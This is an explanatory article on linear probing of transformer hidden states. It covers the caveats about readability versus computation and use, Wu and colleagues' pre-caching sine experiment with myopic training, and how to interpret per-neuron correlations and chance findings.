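# Linear probes for intermediate computations in transformers, and the checks that make them meaningful

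## What does a linear probe measure?

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal states to test whether a weighted sum of the numbers in those states recovers some quantity of interest. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the network's. The quantity, or *target*, may be a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, or an intermediate result that the network might need to reach its answer, such as the carry in an addition. Researchers fit the same kind of probe at many places in a network and compare the scores, hoping to learn whether and where the network computes the target. But a probe can also score well for other reasons. For example, the target may already have been plain in the input, so the network didn't need to compute it.

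### Layers and positions

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes in a sequence of elements, such as words, fragments of words, digits or plain numbers. For each element it keeps a vector, the *hidden state*, which it updates at every layer. These vectors form a grid with a column for each position in the sequence and a row for each layer. Each cell holds h(ℓ, n), the hidden state at position n after layer ℓ. The bottom row, layer 0, holds the states before any layer has acted. In the small transformers that Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained for *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, each layer 0 state is a linear transformation of the input at that position plus a vector that marks the position. Those transformers have 64 positions and two layers above layer 0, so each input sequence produces a grid of 192 vectors, each containing 128 numbers.

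Two operations lead from one row to the next. *Attention* forms, at each position, weighted averages of linear images of the hidden states in the row below, with weights that themselves depend on those states. The *feedforward block* then applies a nonlinear function to the state at each position separately, the same function everywhere. Both operations add their result to the existing state. Leaving aside normalisation, which rescales the vectors, one layer takes the following form, adapted from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose *Understanding AI from the Inside* surveys research on the internal workings of networks:

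a(ℓ, n) = h(ℓ−1, n) + Attention(h(ℓ−1, 1), …, h(ℓ−1, n))

h(ℓ, n) = a(ℓ, n) + W₂ σ(W₁ a(ℓ, n) + b₁) + b₂

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In these language models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so h(ℓ, n) depends only on inputs 1 to n. Wu and colleagues think of attention as a "read" operation and the feedforward block as a "compute" operation. This is slightly oversimplified, because the attention weights are also nonlinear functions, but it is a good first guide to where in the grid to expect a nonlinear function of a single input.

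A hidden state is the input vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it, and each term remains in the sum through the final layer unless a later block cancels it. A probe at the tenth layer may therefore pick up something that was already present at layer 0.

### The fit and its score

To probe one cell of the grid, a researcher runs the network on N inputs, records the hidden state hᵢ in that cell for each, and pairs it with the value zᵢ of the target. A regression probe is the weight vector w and constant b that minimise the squared error

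Σ (zᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)²

Its usual score is the share of the target's variance that the fit explains. With ẑᵢ = w·hᵢ + b for the probe's estimate and z̄ for the target's mean,

R² = 1 − Σ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² / Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²

An R² of 1 means that the estimates are exact, and an R² of 0 means that they are no better than always guessing the mean. Wu and colleagues report R² on the same 50,000 sequences they used to fit the probe. With 128 weights and a constant to adjust, a probe for an unrelated target would reach an R² of about 0.003 by chance, so reusing the data inflates their results very little. With few examples and wide states the inflation would be large, and R² would have to be measured on fresh data.

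When the target is a category, the probe computes one weighted sum per category and turns the sums into probabilities:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

The softmax function exponentiates each sum and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to 1. The fit minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct category. Researchers then usually report accuracy. The probe's boundaries between categories are flat, however many dimensions the state has.

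Some researchers also look at single coordinates of the hidden state, which in this context go by the name of *neurons*. The *per-neuron correlation* is the Pearson correlation between neuron j and the target across many inputs:

ρⱼ = Cov(hⱼ, z) / √(Var(hⱼ) Var(z))

The Pearson correlation between a neuron's activation and the target quantity runs from −1 to 1, and its square equals the R² of a linear regression probe that uses only that neuron.

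### Why linear?

According to Belinkov's critical review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the earliest such work is probably that of Köhn and of Gupta and colleagues, both in 2015. They trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The name and much of the reasoning come from Alain and Bengio's work on image classifiers, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a separate softmax probe to the features at each layer to predict the image's correct label, and compared the probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many points without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a deep network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error was 99% on the raw image, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, falling at almost every step in between. They also used probes to diagnose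 a deliberately over-deep network of 128 layers, in which they had added a connection that skipped the first half. The probes showed that the skipped half carried no useful signal, although the network as a whole was training successfully.

Alain and Bengio kept the probes linear for two main reasons. The first is that the final layer of a neural network classifier is a linear map followed by a softmax, so the earlier layers have to bring the features into a form that a linear classifier can handle. A linear probe measures how far this has progressed. The second is that fitting a linear softmax classifier is a convex problem, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a false minimum, and a poor score reflects the features and not an unlucky fit. Colleagues had suggested probes with several layers, but Alain and Bengio thought these premature because they would give up convexity.

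In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) extend the first of these reasons to transformers. Transformers use fixed linear maps to move content between positions in attention and to convert the last hidden state into scores for each possible next word. They prove that any feature the network passes on through such a map must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts, which a linear probe can find. The theorem covers only features that some linear map reads out, and a feedforward block can use quantities represented in other forms.

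### What processing can and cannot add

The ResNet result looks paradoxical. Probes predict the label better and better with depth, yet the deeper layers see nothing except what the earlier layers hand on. Alain and Bengio state the difficulty with the data processing inequality, a standard theorem about mutual information (the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another). If Z depends on X only by way of Y, then

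I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

A hidden state is a function of the inputs, so anyone who has the inputs can calculate the state and any prediction made from it. The best possible prediction from the state is therefore never better than the best possible prediction from the inputs. Their example is a photograph of a lion beside the same image file written as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain everything in the photograph, but only the photograph is useful to a person standing in front of the lion.

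In a transformer, however, a position can gain information from one layer to the next. At layer 0, the state at position n depends only on input n, and attention then brings in content from earlier positions. The state at position n never contains more information than inputs 1 to n together.

If a network's hidden states keep all the information in its input, a probe cannot show which information has survived to a given layer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pointed out that if no two sentences give the same hidden states, the sentence can in principle be recovered from the states, which then hold exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence does. They assumed this uniqueness for the language model BERT. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence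 Invertible*, proved it for transformers in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens: with random initial weights and any finite number of ordinary training steps, different prompts give different states at the last position with probability one. The proof needs smooth nonlinear functions and a finite vocabulary, so it does not cover every network that researchers probe. They also made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two prompts that gave the same state.

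If the words of a prompt determine the value of the target, the state at the last position almost certainly determines it too, so we don't need a probe to establish that the information exists. The form of that information varies from layer to layer. An experiment by Saurez and colleagues shows how this affects a linear probe. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97 and replaced its usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The nonlinear output layer reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In other training runs, the network happened to arrange its number vectors in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded as well.

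Pimentel and colleagues argued, against Alain and Bengio, that anyone estimating information should use the most powerful probe available, since a weaker one gives a looser lower bound. This is correct for estimation, but they recognized that it makes probing a laborious way to learn something already known, and they recommended that the field study "ease of extraction" instead. Their measurements support this advice. In six of eleven languages, BERT's states appeared to hold less information about parts of speech than a simple table of word vectors. The data processing inequality rules this out, and they attributed the result to the difficulty of fitting probes on finite data. Restricting probes to linear functions makes them a meaningful test of what a network has computed. V-information, the information that a restricted family of predictors can extract, makes this idea precise.

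### Four claims

Reports of successful probes tend to slide between four statements about a target:

1. The inputs determine it.
2. It is linearly readable at this layer and position.
3. The network computed it.
4. The network uses it.

A toy network with two independent inputs, x and u, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, is enough to pull them apart. Its hidden state has three coordinates, and its one layer adds x² to the last of them:

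Layer 0: (x, u, 0)

Layer 1: (x, u, x²), with output u

At layer 0 the inputs determine x², but no linear probe can recover it. The covariance of x with x² is the mean of x³, which is zero by symmetry, and u is independent of x. The best linear fit is therefore a constant, with an R² of 0. At layer 1 a linear probe can recover x perfectly, although no layer computed it, because x was an input and the addition carried it to layer 1. A probe can also recover x² at layer 1 with an R² of 1, and the network did compute it, but the output is u, so changing the third coordinate cannot affect the output.

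*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) bases its definitions on similar examples. Encoding depends only on the state and the target, while decodability also depends on the family of readouts and the error one will tolerate. Use means that the network's output changes when the target is set to a different value, and testing for it requires intervening on the network. The four statements also do not form a strict hierarchy, since the modular-division network depended on its hidden states for the right answer even in the runs where a linear probe could barely read that answer from them.

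Real networks show the same gaps less cleanly. Readability without any learning is common enough that Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, treat it as the default for wide networks, because a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features can approximate almost any smooth target. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a parallel in neuroscience to readability without use. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of those regions predict how the person will categorise it. Belinkov traces the problem to the probing procedure, in which researchers train the probe on states extracted from an already trained network, without using the network's own output.

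A single score therefore directly measures only linear readability, out of everything in the list. Comparing scores across layers can also give evidence about what a layer computes. In the toy network, the R² for x is 1 at both layers, while the R² for x² rises from 0 to 1, which suggests that the layer made x² linearly readable.

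## How can probes show where a quantity is computed?

When a probe recovers a quantity at some layer and position, the network may have computed it there or copied it from another position. Comparing probe scores across many layers and positions can distinguish the two cases. Wu and colleagues built a task in which computing and copying produce different patterns of scores, and in which a network has no reason to compute the probed quantity except to help later positions.

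### Preparing for later positions

A language model is trained to predict the next word at every position, and the loss at a position depends only on the prediction made there. Yet earlier researchers had found that a hidden state also carries information about words further ahead. Wu and colleagues set out two explanations. Under *pre-caching*, the network computes something at position n that does not help the prediction there, because it will be useful at later positions. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the features that most help the current prediction also happen to be useful later.

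Ordinary training can reward pre-caching. Imagine that each of the 64 positions in a sequence had its own copy of the weights, θ₁ to θ₆₄, and let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j. Attention lets position j read earlier states, so ℓⱼ depends on every θᵢ with i ≤ j. In a real transformer all positions share one set of weights, and its gradient is the sum over all these imagined copies:

Σᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

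The single sum improves each position's own prediction. The double sum changes what the network does at position i to improve predictions at later positions, and only this part of the gradient can teach a network to pre-cache. The Alignment Forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* had already argued in 2023 that the training goal of models like GPT is not "cognitively-myopic", but how much of a trained network's behaviour comes from the double sum was still an open question.

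### The sine task

At each position n the network receives two numbers. One, xₙ, comes from a standard normal distribution. The other, zₙ, is a switch that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. All the draws are independent. The correct output is

yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ

When the switch is off, the network only has to repeat the number it has just received. When the switch is on, it has to multiply each of the ten numbers before that one by 10 and add up the sines of the results. The factor of 10 makes sin(10xₙ) oscillate so fast that it has almost no linear relation to xₙ, so a linear probe cannot obtain it from the raw input.

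The sum starts at the previous position, so sin(10xₙ) is not part of yₙ, whichever way the switch is set. It can only affect yₙ₊₁ to yₙ₊₁₀. If a probe finds sin(10xₙ) at position n, the breadcrumbs hypothesis cannot explain it, because the value does not help the model's prediction at that position.

Another possible explanation is that positions share weights. A network might learn to compute a feature because some positions need it for their own outputs, and the same weights would then compute it at positions where it has no use. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this *circuit sharing* in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. The sine task rules it out because no position's correct output ever contains the sine of its own input.

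### Ways to solve it with two layers

Wu and colleagues describe two algorithms that a two-layer transformer might learn:

| Step | Pre-caching | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, feedforward | compute Fₙ = sin(10xₙ) | nothing |
| Layer 2, attention | read Fₙ₋₁ to Fₙ₋₁₀ | read xₙ₋₁ to xₙ₋₁₀ |
| Layer 2, feedforward | choose between the sum of the ten values and xₙ | compute ten sines, add them, and choose between the sum and xₙ |

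The pre-caching algorithm gives each layer an easy job. In layer 1, the feedforward block has to approximate a function of one variable. Its 512 units each replace negative numbers with zero, so each can add one bend to a piecewise linear curve. Almost all values of xₙ lie between −3 and 3, where sin(10x) completes between nine and ten waves, which leaves more than 50 bends per wave. In layer 2, an attention head that gives equal weight to the previous ten positions delivers the average of their F values, a tenth of the sum S. The feedforward block then only has to apply the switch. With r(t) for the larger of t and 0, two units are enough to pass S on when z = 1 and block it when z = 0:

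z · S = r(S − 10(1 − z)) − r(−S − 10(1 − z))

This works because S always lies between −10 and 10. Two more units can handle xₙ in the same way.

The brute-force algorithm does all its nonlinear computation in one feedforward block, which has to compute a function of ten variables. Wu and colleagues expect the block to approximate this function poorly, citing an upper bound on error that grows exponentially with the number of variables for a network of fixed size. But that bound applies to functions in general, and this one is a sum of ten single-variable functions. If the 512 units were divided among the sines, each sine would still get about five bends per wave. Getting the ten numbers to the block may be harder. Each layer has two attention heads, and a head whose weights depend only on position delivers a single weighted sum of the earlier x values. The block cannot recover the ten sines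 from two such sums.

A third solution needs no pre-caching. In layer 1, a head attends to the previous position and the feedforward block computes sin(10xₙ₋₁), which helps the prediction at position n because it is one of the ten terms of yₙ. In layer 2, a head attends equally to positions n to n−9, whose states hold sin(10xₙ₋₁) to sin(10xₙ₋₁₀), and collects the whole sum. Each position computes only values that its own output uses, and later positions reuse them as breadcrumbs. This shifted algorithm requires one more attention step than the pre-caching algorithm but no more feedforward capacity.

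### The probe results

Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on the task for each of four values of p: 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The networks were small, two-layer versions of the GPT-2 architecture, with a linear map from the last hidden state to the output. They trained each network for one pass over 30 million sequences.

They then ran 50,000 evaluation sequences through each network. For every layer and every lag i, they fitted a separate linear regression to predict sin(10xₙ₋ᵢ) from the hidden state at position n. At lag 0, the target is computed from the position's own input. The paper describes the evaluation sequences inconsistently. The switch is always on according to the results caption, but according to the appendix it is on with the same probability as in training. The x values have the same distribution either way.

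Of the quantities examined, the layer 0 state contained only xₙ. The layer 1 state also contained sin(10xₙ), but none of the earlier sines. The layer 2 state contained sin(10xₙ) and all ten earlier sines. The next table compares this pattern with what each algorithm would produce.

| Readable at position n | Pre-caching | Brute force | Shifted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0: any sine | no | no | no | no |
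| Layer 1: sin(10xₙ) | yes | no | no | yes |
| Layer 1: earlier sines | no | no | sin(10xₙ₋₁) | no |
| Layer 2: sin(10xₙ) | yes | no | no | yes |
| Layer 2: the ten earlier sines | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only the pre-caching algorithm matches in every row. The layer 1 result for a lag of 0 is the most informative. No state at layer 0 holds a linearly readable sine at any position, so layer 1 could not have copied the value and must have computed it with a nonlinear step. That step probably happens in the feedforward block, because the sine depends on one number that is already in the state. These probes cannot confirm this because they were applied only to states after a whole layer, but a probe on the state between attention and the feedforward block could confirm it.

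The layer 1 and layer 2 results together suggest that the network copies the earlier sines, though the layer 2 results alone would look the same if it recomputed them from the earlier inputs. After layer 1, the sine of the input at position 20 is readable at position 20 but not at positions 21 to 30. After layer 2, it is readable at those positions too. Attention moves information by linear maps, so once the sine is linearly readable at position 20, attention can deliver it to position 21 without further nonlinear computation. It would be strange for a network to compute the sine at position 20, where it has no use, and then compute it again at ten later positions. Still, this is an inference from the order in which values appear. Confirming it would require overwriting the sine at position 20 after layer 1 and checking that the later outputs change accordingly.

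The layer 2 scores for the earlier sines need a different yardstick from the layer 1 score. The pre-caching algorithm never needs the ten sines separately in layer 2, only their sum. If each sine has variance v, their sum has variance 10v, because they are independent, and the covariance between the sum and any one sine is v. A probe that can read only the sum therefore recovers a single sine with

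R² = v² / (v · 10v) = 0.1

A perfect solution would therefore give an R² of around 0.1 for each of the ten lags. Wu and colleagues' correlations with single neurons suggest that the networks store the sum, since the ten sines share a single direction in the hidden state.

A probe can still read the position's own sine after layer 2, because nothing has cancelled it from the state. The network can no longer use this value, since the output map does not depend on it. Someone who probed only the last layer would find eleven sines at position n and could not tell from that which of them contribute to the output.

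### Removing the incentive

The probes show that the networks compute sin(10xₙ) early, but not why they learned to. To test whether the losses at later positions are responsible, Wu and colleagues also trained networks with the double sum removed from the gradient, which they call *myopic training*. The loss at one position then sends no gradient back into the hidden states of earlier positions. The architecture, data and forward pass stay the same, so later positions can still read earlier states.

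In myopic training, attention reads a detached copy of each earlier state, which has the same numbers but passes no gradient back. The loss at the reading position still trains the weights that turn these copies into keys and values, the vectors that attention compares and averages. A myopic network can therefore learn which earlier positions to attend to and how to use their states, but the loss at position 25 cannot train it to store useful information at position 20.

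With shared weights, "caring only about the present" needs a careful definition, because any change to the weights alters the past states as well. Wu and colleagues write ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) for the loss at position i when the earlier positions use weights θ̃ and position i uses θ. The weights θ̃ are myopic if choosing θ = θ̃ minimises

Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

At a myopic solution θ̃, no other weights would do better at the present position, given the past that θ̃ has produced. Myopic gradient descent provably converges to such a solution if the loss is strongly convex and smooth and depends sufficiently more on the present weights than on the past ones. A transformer's loss is not convex, so the theorem supports the method's design but does not guarantee that a given training run ends at a myopic solution.

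The resulting losses differ enormously:

| p | Ordinary training | Myopic training | Myopic loss as a multiple of ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 | 61 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 | 340 |
| 1 | 0.0074 | 1.26 | 170 |

These are Huber losses, which equal half the squared error for small errors and grow linearly for large ones. Wu and colleagues divided them by p because the network has to find the sum in only a fraction p of cases and can repeat its input in the rest. A network that repeats xₙ correctly when the switch is off and answers zero when it is on would score 1.26. At p = 1, the switch is always on, so this is the score for always answering zero.

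At p = 0.3, ordinary training reaches 0.0030, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.08 or less on a sum whose standard deviation is about 2.2. The myopic network's 1.03 is only 18% better than ignoring the sum. At p = 1, the myopic network does no better than always answering zero. This may be because xₙ then has no use at position n, so the loss there does not train the network even to preserve xₙ for other positions to read. Rofin and colleagues argue more generally that if a feature is useless for the immediate prediction at every position, a network can learn it from myopic training only by accident.

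In the shifted algorithm, each position computes only a term of its own output. A network that followed it could therefore have a loss near zero and still satisfy the definition of myopic weights, so Wu and colleagues go too far in concluding that a transformer cannot do well on this task without pre-caching. The myopic networks did not learn this algorithm, however. The losses show that, with this architecture and training procedure, the gradient from later positions accounts for nearly all of the ordinary networks' success. The probes show that these networks used that gradient to learn the sine of the current input, not of the previous one.

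### Probing the myopic networks

Wu and colleagues published R² values only for ordinarily trained networks. A myopic network should have no readable sin(10xₙ) after layer 1, but they did not report that comparison. They did report correlations with single neurons for a myopic network at p = 0.3, which suggest a crude version of the brute-force algorithm.

Rofin and colleagues fitted probes to both kinds of network on other tasks. In one task, each sequence has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of three. The first ten are random, and the last ten come from whichever tokens most often followed the token A in the first half. A two-layer transformer can solve this by using layer 1 to mark each position that immediately follows an A, and layer 2 to attend to the marked positions. During the first half, the mark doesn't help predict the next token, which is random.

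Rofin and colleagues trained ordinary and myopic networks, and gave some of each kind separate weights for the two halves of the sequence to block circuit sharing. Then they probed the first-half states after layer 1 for the mark. Probe scores were worst in the myopic networks with separate weights, and lifting either restriction improved them. None of the myopic networks learned to solve the task. A simpler task, in which the second half repeats the most frequent tokens of the first, gave the same ordering of probe scores. The result supports the interpretation of the sine experiment, because removing the gradient from later positions made the prepared feature harder to read. It also shows why the sine task's design matters, since some of the readability in these two tasks came from shared weights rather than pre-caching.

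As a check that does not involve probes, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padding each number with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The extra zeros carry no information, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. Ordinary networks did better with the longer padding, but the myopic network's accuracy on two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. Myopic training does not reward computing ahead at a padding position, because that does not help predict the next zero, and the longer input makes the relevant digits harder to find. On natural text, myopic training had a much smaller effect, raising GPT-2's cross-entropy from 3.28 to 3.40.

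### A value that is rarely used

One might expect a network to pre-cache only what it will probably use. At p = 0.01, a sine computed at position n matters only if at least one of the next ten switches is on. The probability that none of them is on is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

About 90% of the time at p = 0.01, then, the network computes a sine that no later position uses. This falls to 35% at p = 0.1 and 3% at p = 0.3. Wu and colleagues still found the same pattern of probe scores at p = 0.01, with sin(10xₙ) readable after layer 1.

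The network cannot compute the sine only when it will matter, because future switches are independent of everything it has seen by position n. It must compute the sine for all inputs or for none. Whether it learns to do so depends on the average benefit over training, which is still considerable when the sum is rarely needed. Each training step used 512 sequences of 64 positions, so even at p = 0.01 about 330 positions per step needed the sum. Computing the sine also takes little capacity from other work, because layer 1 has almost nothing else to do in this task. The rarity does seem to slow learning. The normalised loss at p = 0.01 is 0.096, which is 32 times the loss at p = 0.3 but still less than a tenth of the myopic network's loss.

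Language models are less likely to have spare capacity than the model trained on the sine task, so they are more likely to reveal whether preparing for later positions (pre-caching) interferes with predicting the next token. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding an extra step after each token to make the prediction, so that the step that reads the token could specialise in supplying information to later positions. This lowered the loss at all five model sizes tested, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. At the largest size, the loss fell from 2.458 to 2.390. With the same extra step but no division of roles, it fell to 2.410, so about 70% of the improvement came from the additional computation and the rest from the separation. By that measure, pre-caching does worsen next-token prediction in language models, but only modestly.

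## What do correlations with single neurons add?

An R² gives one number per target for the whole hidden state, so it doesn't show which neurons carry the target or whether several targets share neurons. A table of correlations between each neuron and each target can help with both questions. Wu and colleagues plotted such tables for networks they trained on the sine task with p = 0.3, using the raw inputs and the sines at different lags as targets.

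### Ten sines along one direction

After layer 2 of the ordinarily trained network, the ten earlier sines share one pattern of stripes. The neurons that correlate most strongly with sin(10xₙ₋₁) are also the ones that correlate most strongly with sin(10xₙ₋₂), and so on up to lag 10. To see what this implies, let sᵢ stand for sin(10xₙ₋ᵢ) and write the hidden state as

h = u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + u₁₀s₁₀ + rest

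Each uᵢ is a vector of 128 numbers, the direction along which the network stores sᵢ, and the rest is uncorrelated with the sines. The sines are independent and have the same variance v, so the correlation of neuron j with sᵢ is

ρⱼ(sᵢ) = √v · uᵢⱼ / σⱼ

where uᵢⱼ is entry j of uᵢ and σⱼ is the neuron's standard deviation. Since σⱼ is the same for every target, two sines can have the same pattern of correlations only if their directions are the same. With ten identical patterns, the first ten terms collapse into u · (s₁ + … + s₁₀). The network then stores only the sum S, and no linear readout can take it apart again.

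A neuron that holds S and nothing else correlates with each of the ten sines at

v / √(10v · v) = 1/√10 ≈ 0.32

Anything else in the neuron lowers this correlation. Its square is the R² of 0.1 expected from a probe that can read only the sum. If the state contains the sum only when the switch is on, the correlation falls to √(p/10), which is 0.17 at p = 0.3, and R² falls to 0.03. Wu and colleagues show their own R² values only in a plot.

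An R² of 0.1 for each sine would also result if the network stored the ten sines along ten separate directions, each with noise whose variance is nine times the sine's. In that case, the stripes would differ from lag to lag. A probe for S itself could also distinguish the two cases, since its R² would be close to 1 if the network stored the sum and 0.1 if it stored the sines separately, but Wu and colleagues fitted probes only to the individual sines. The evidence that the network stores a sum therefore comes from the table of correlations.

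The same table shows that the state also contains the position's own sine and many of the earlier raw inputs, along different directions from the sum. Attention must have brought in the earlier inputs, because the layer 0 state at position n contains only that position's input.

### Weak neurons and strong probes

Single neurons can make a target look absent when a probe would read it perfectly. Suppose that the neurons are uncorrelated with one another, and rescale each to a variance of 1. The least-squares weight for neuron j is then its correlation with the target, and each neuron contributes separately to the fit:

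R² = ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ₁₂₈²

If a linear probe can predict the target perfectly and all 128 neurons contribute equally, each neuron's correlation with the target is 1/√128, or about 0.09. Someone who checked the neurons one at a time for a strong correlation would find none.

Real neurons do correlate with one another, and the general formula takes this into account:

R² = ρᵀ C⁻¹ ρ

Here ρ is the list of correlations with the target and C is the matrix of correlations among the neurons. (If some neurons duplicate others, C has no inverse and the duplicates must be dropped first.) The squared correlations can now add up to far more than R², because neurons carry overlapping information, or to far less, because one neuron can cancel the noise in another. As an example of cancellation, let z be the target and u an unrelated quantity, both with variance 1. If one neuron holds z + 10u and another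 holds u, their correlations with z are only 0.10 and 0, but subtracting ten times the second from the first gives z exactly.

| Content of the hidden state | Correlation of single neurons with the target | R² of a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Target on one neuron, nothing related on the others | 1 for one neuron, 0 for the rest | 1 |
| Target spread evenly over 128 uncorrelated neurons | 0.09 for each | 1 |
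| Two neurons, z + 10u and u | 0.10 and 0 | 1 |
| 128 neurons that all hold the sum of ten sines; target is one sine | 0.32 for each | 0.1 |

The neurons in the last row correlate with their target more than three times as strongly as those in the second row, but the probe explains only a tenth as much of the variance.

### The choice of axes

The first two rows of the table can describe the same network in different coordinates. If every hidden state h is multiplied by a rotation matrix Q, a probe with weights Qw makes the same estimate, w·h, that a probe with weights w made before the rotation, so R² stays the same. The correlations with single coordinates change, and a suitable rotation can turn a target spread over 128 neurons into a target on one neuron. If the matrices that read from and write to the hidden state are rotated to match, the network's output stays the same, again leaving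 aside normalisation.

There is therefore no special reason to expect a network to store information in the individual neurons of a hidden state. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) contrasts these neurons with the units inside a feedforward block. The block applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately, so a rotation before that step would change the result. These units form a *privileged basis*, in which a single axis is more likely to mean something by itself. Gurnee and colleagues see no reason to expect the same of the hidden state, apart from possible side effects of the optimiser.

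The sine result holds despite this objection, because parallel directions stay parallel under any rotation. The ten sines would still share a pattern, although the stripes would fall on different neurons. Any claim about a particular neuron, however, depends on the axes.

Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, measured how much the axes matter in GPT-2 medium. For each of a dozen token properties, Kearney sampled 5,000 tokens with the property and 5,000 without it. Kearney used half of the sample to set a threshold along each candidate direction and the other half to measure accuracy, where chance was 50%. One set of candidates consisted of the single coordinates of the hidden state. Another consisted of the directions given by the feedforward units' input weights, which each unit uses to compute a weighted sum of the hidden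 state before its nonlinear step.

In the state after attention in layer 3, the best coordinate identified whether a token repeats an earlier one with 63% accuracy, and the best read direction did so with 94%. Luck explains almost none of this gap, even though there are four times as many read directions as coordinates, because the best of 4,096 random guessers would reach only about 53% on 5,000 tokens. The advantage of read directions depends on the property. In the same state, the best coordinate identified whether a token is third-last in its sentence with 59% accuracy, and the best read direction with 62%.

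### Chance among thousands of neurons

Chance correlations are much larger in small samples. Across N inputs, the correlation between two unrelated quantities varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. For 300 inputs this is 0.058, so 5% of unrelated neurons will show a correlation beyond ±0.11 and pass the usual significance test. BERT-base has 12 layers of 768 neurons, or 9,216 in all. If none of them were related to the target, about 460 would still pass. If the neurons were also independent of each other, the strongest correlation would typically be about 0.23, which would look like a real relationship if a researcher reported only that neuron.

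The sine experiment used 50,000 sequences, so the 5% significance threshold for a correlation is below 0.01. Chance therefore can't explain either the correlation of 0.32 for a neuron that holds the sum or the 0.09 for a target spread evenly across neurons.

In a well-known case of this problem from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found small regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions shown. They had tested many regions without adjusting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) did a similar experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, using an untrained BERT with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaged the hidden states over each sentence, and correlated the averages with the sentences' positive or negative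 labels. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level.

They correlated the label with *principal components*, the directions along which the states vary most, rather than with single neurons, which are a different choice of axes. Principal components are uncorrelated with one another by construction, so their squared correlations with the label add up exactly to the R² of a probe that uses them all. With 300 sentences, a component unrelated to the label adds about 1/299 on average, so a hundred of them would give an R² of about 0.33 on the sentences used for the fit but would not help predict the label on new ones.

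Statisticians have standard corrections for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of even one false positive below 5%. With 9,216 neurons and 300 inputs, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.26 to count. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

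p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 · k/m

and accepts the first k results. This limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to 5%, provided the tests are independent or depend on each other only in certain benign ways.

Another option is to shuffle the labels many times, recompute the whole table each time and record its largest correlation. A real result should exceed nearly all of these maxima. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the hidden states, so this method accounts for the correlations among neurons. Bonferroni's method is too strict because it ignores them.

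All three methods guard only against chance correlations. A random network still passes on information about its input words, and some words are more common in negative reviews, so a few of its neurons may correlate with the label no matter how many sentences one collects. Méloux and colleagues therefore regard the salmon study's error as a simple oversight that such corrections can fix, but consider the difficulties of interpreting networks more fundamental.

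### Probes limited to a few neurons

*Sparse probing* is a compromise between examining neurons one at a time and fitting a probe to all of them. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. Researchers fit it for several values of k and see how quickly the score rises. In the earlier example with 128 uncorrelated neurons, the best k-sparse regression reaches an R² of k/128 if the target is spread evenly across them, and an R² of 1 already at k = 1 if a single neuron encodes it. The curve shows how concentrated the target is, which neither the full probe's R² nor the strongest single correlation can show.

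Choosing the k neurons is hard because the number of possible subsets is enormous. Gurnee and colleagues used two methods. One starts with a larger probe and repeatedly refits it, keeping only the neurons with the largest weights. The other finds the provably best subset, but is practical only for small k. To save time, they first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature, so the subset is provably best only among those neurons. This filter would discard a neuron like the one holding u in the cancellation example, which is useless alone but essential in combination.

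They applied the method to units inside the feedforward blocks of seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and tested more than 100 features on held-out data. Some units seemed dedicated to a single feature, such as one active on French text. Setting such a unit to zero raised the loss on French by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest, which has more than 40 times as many units.

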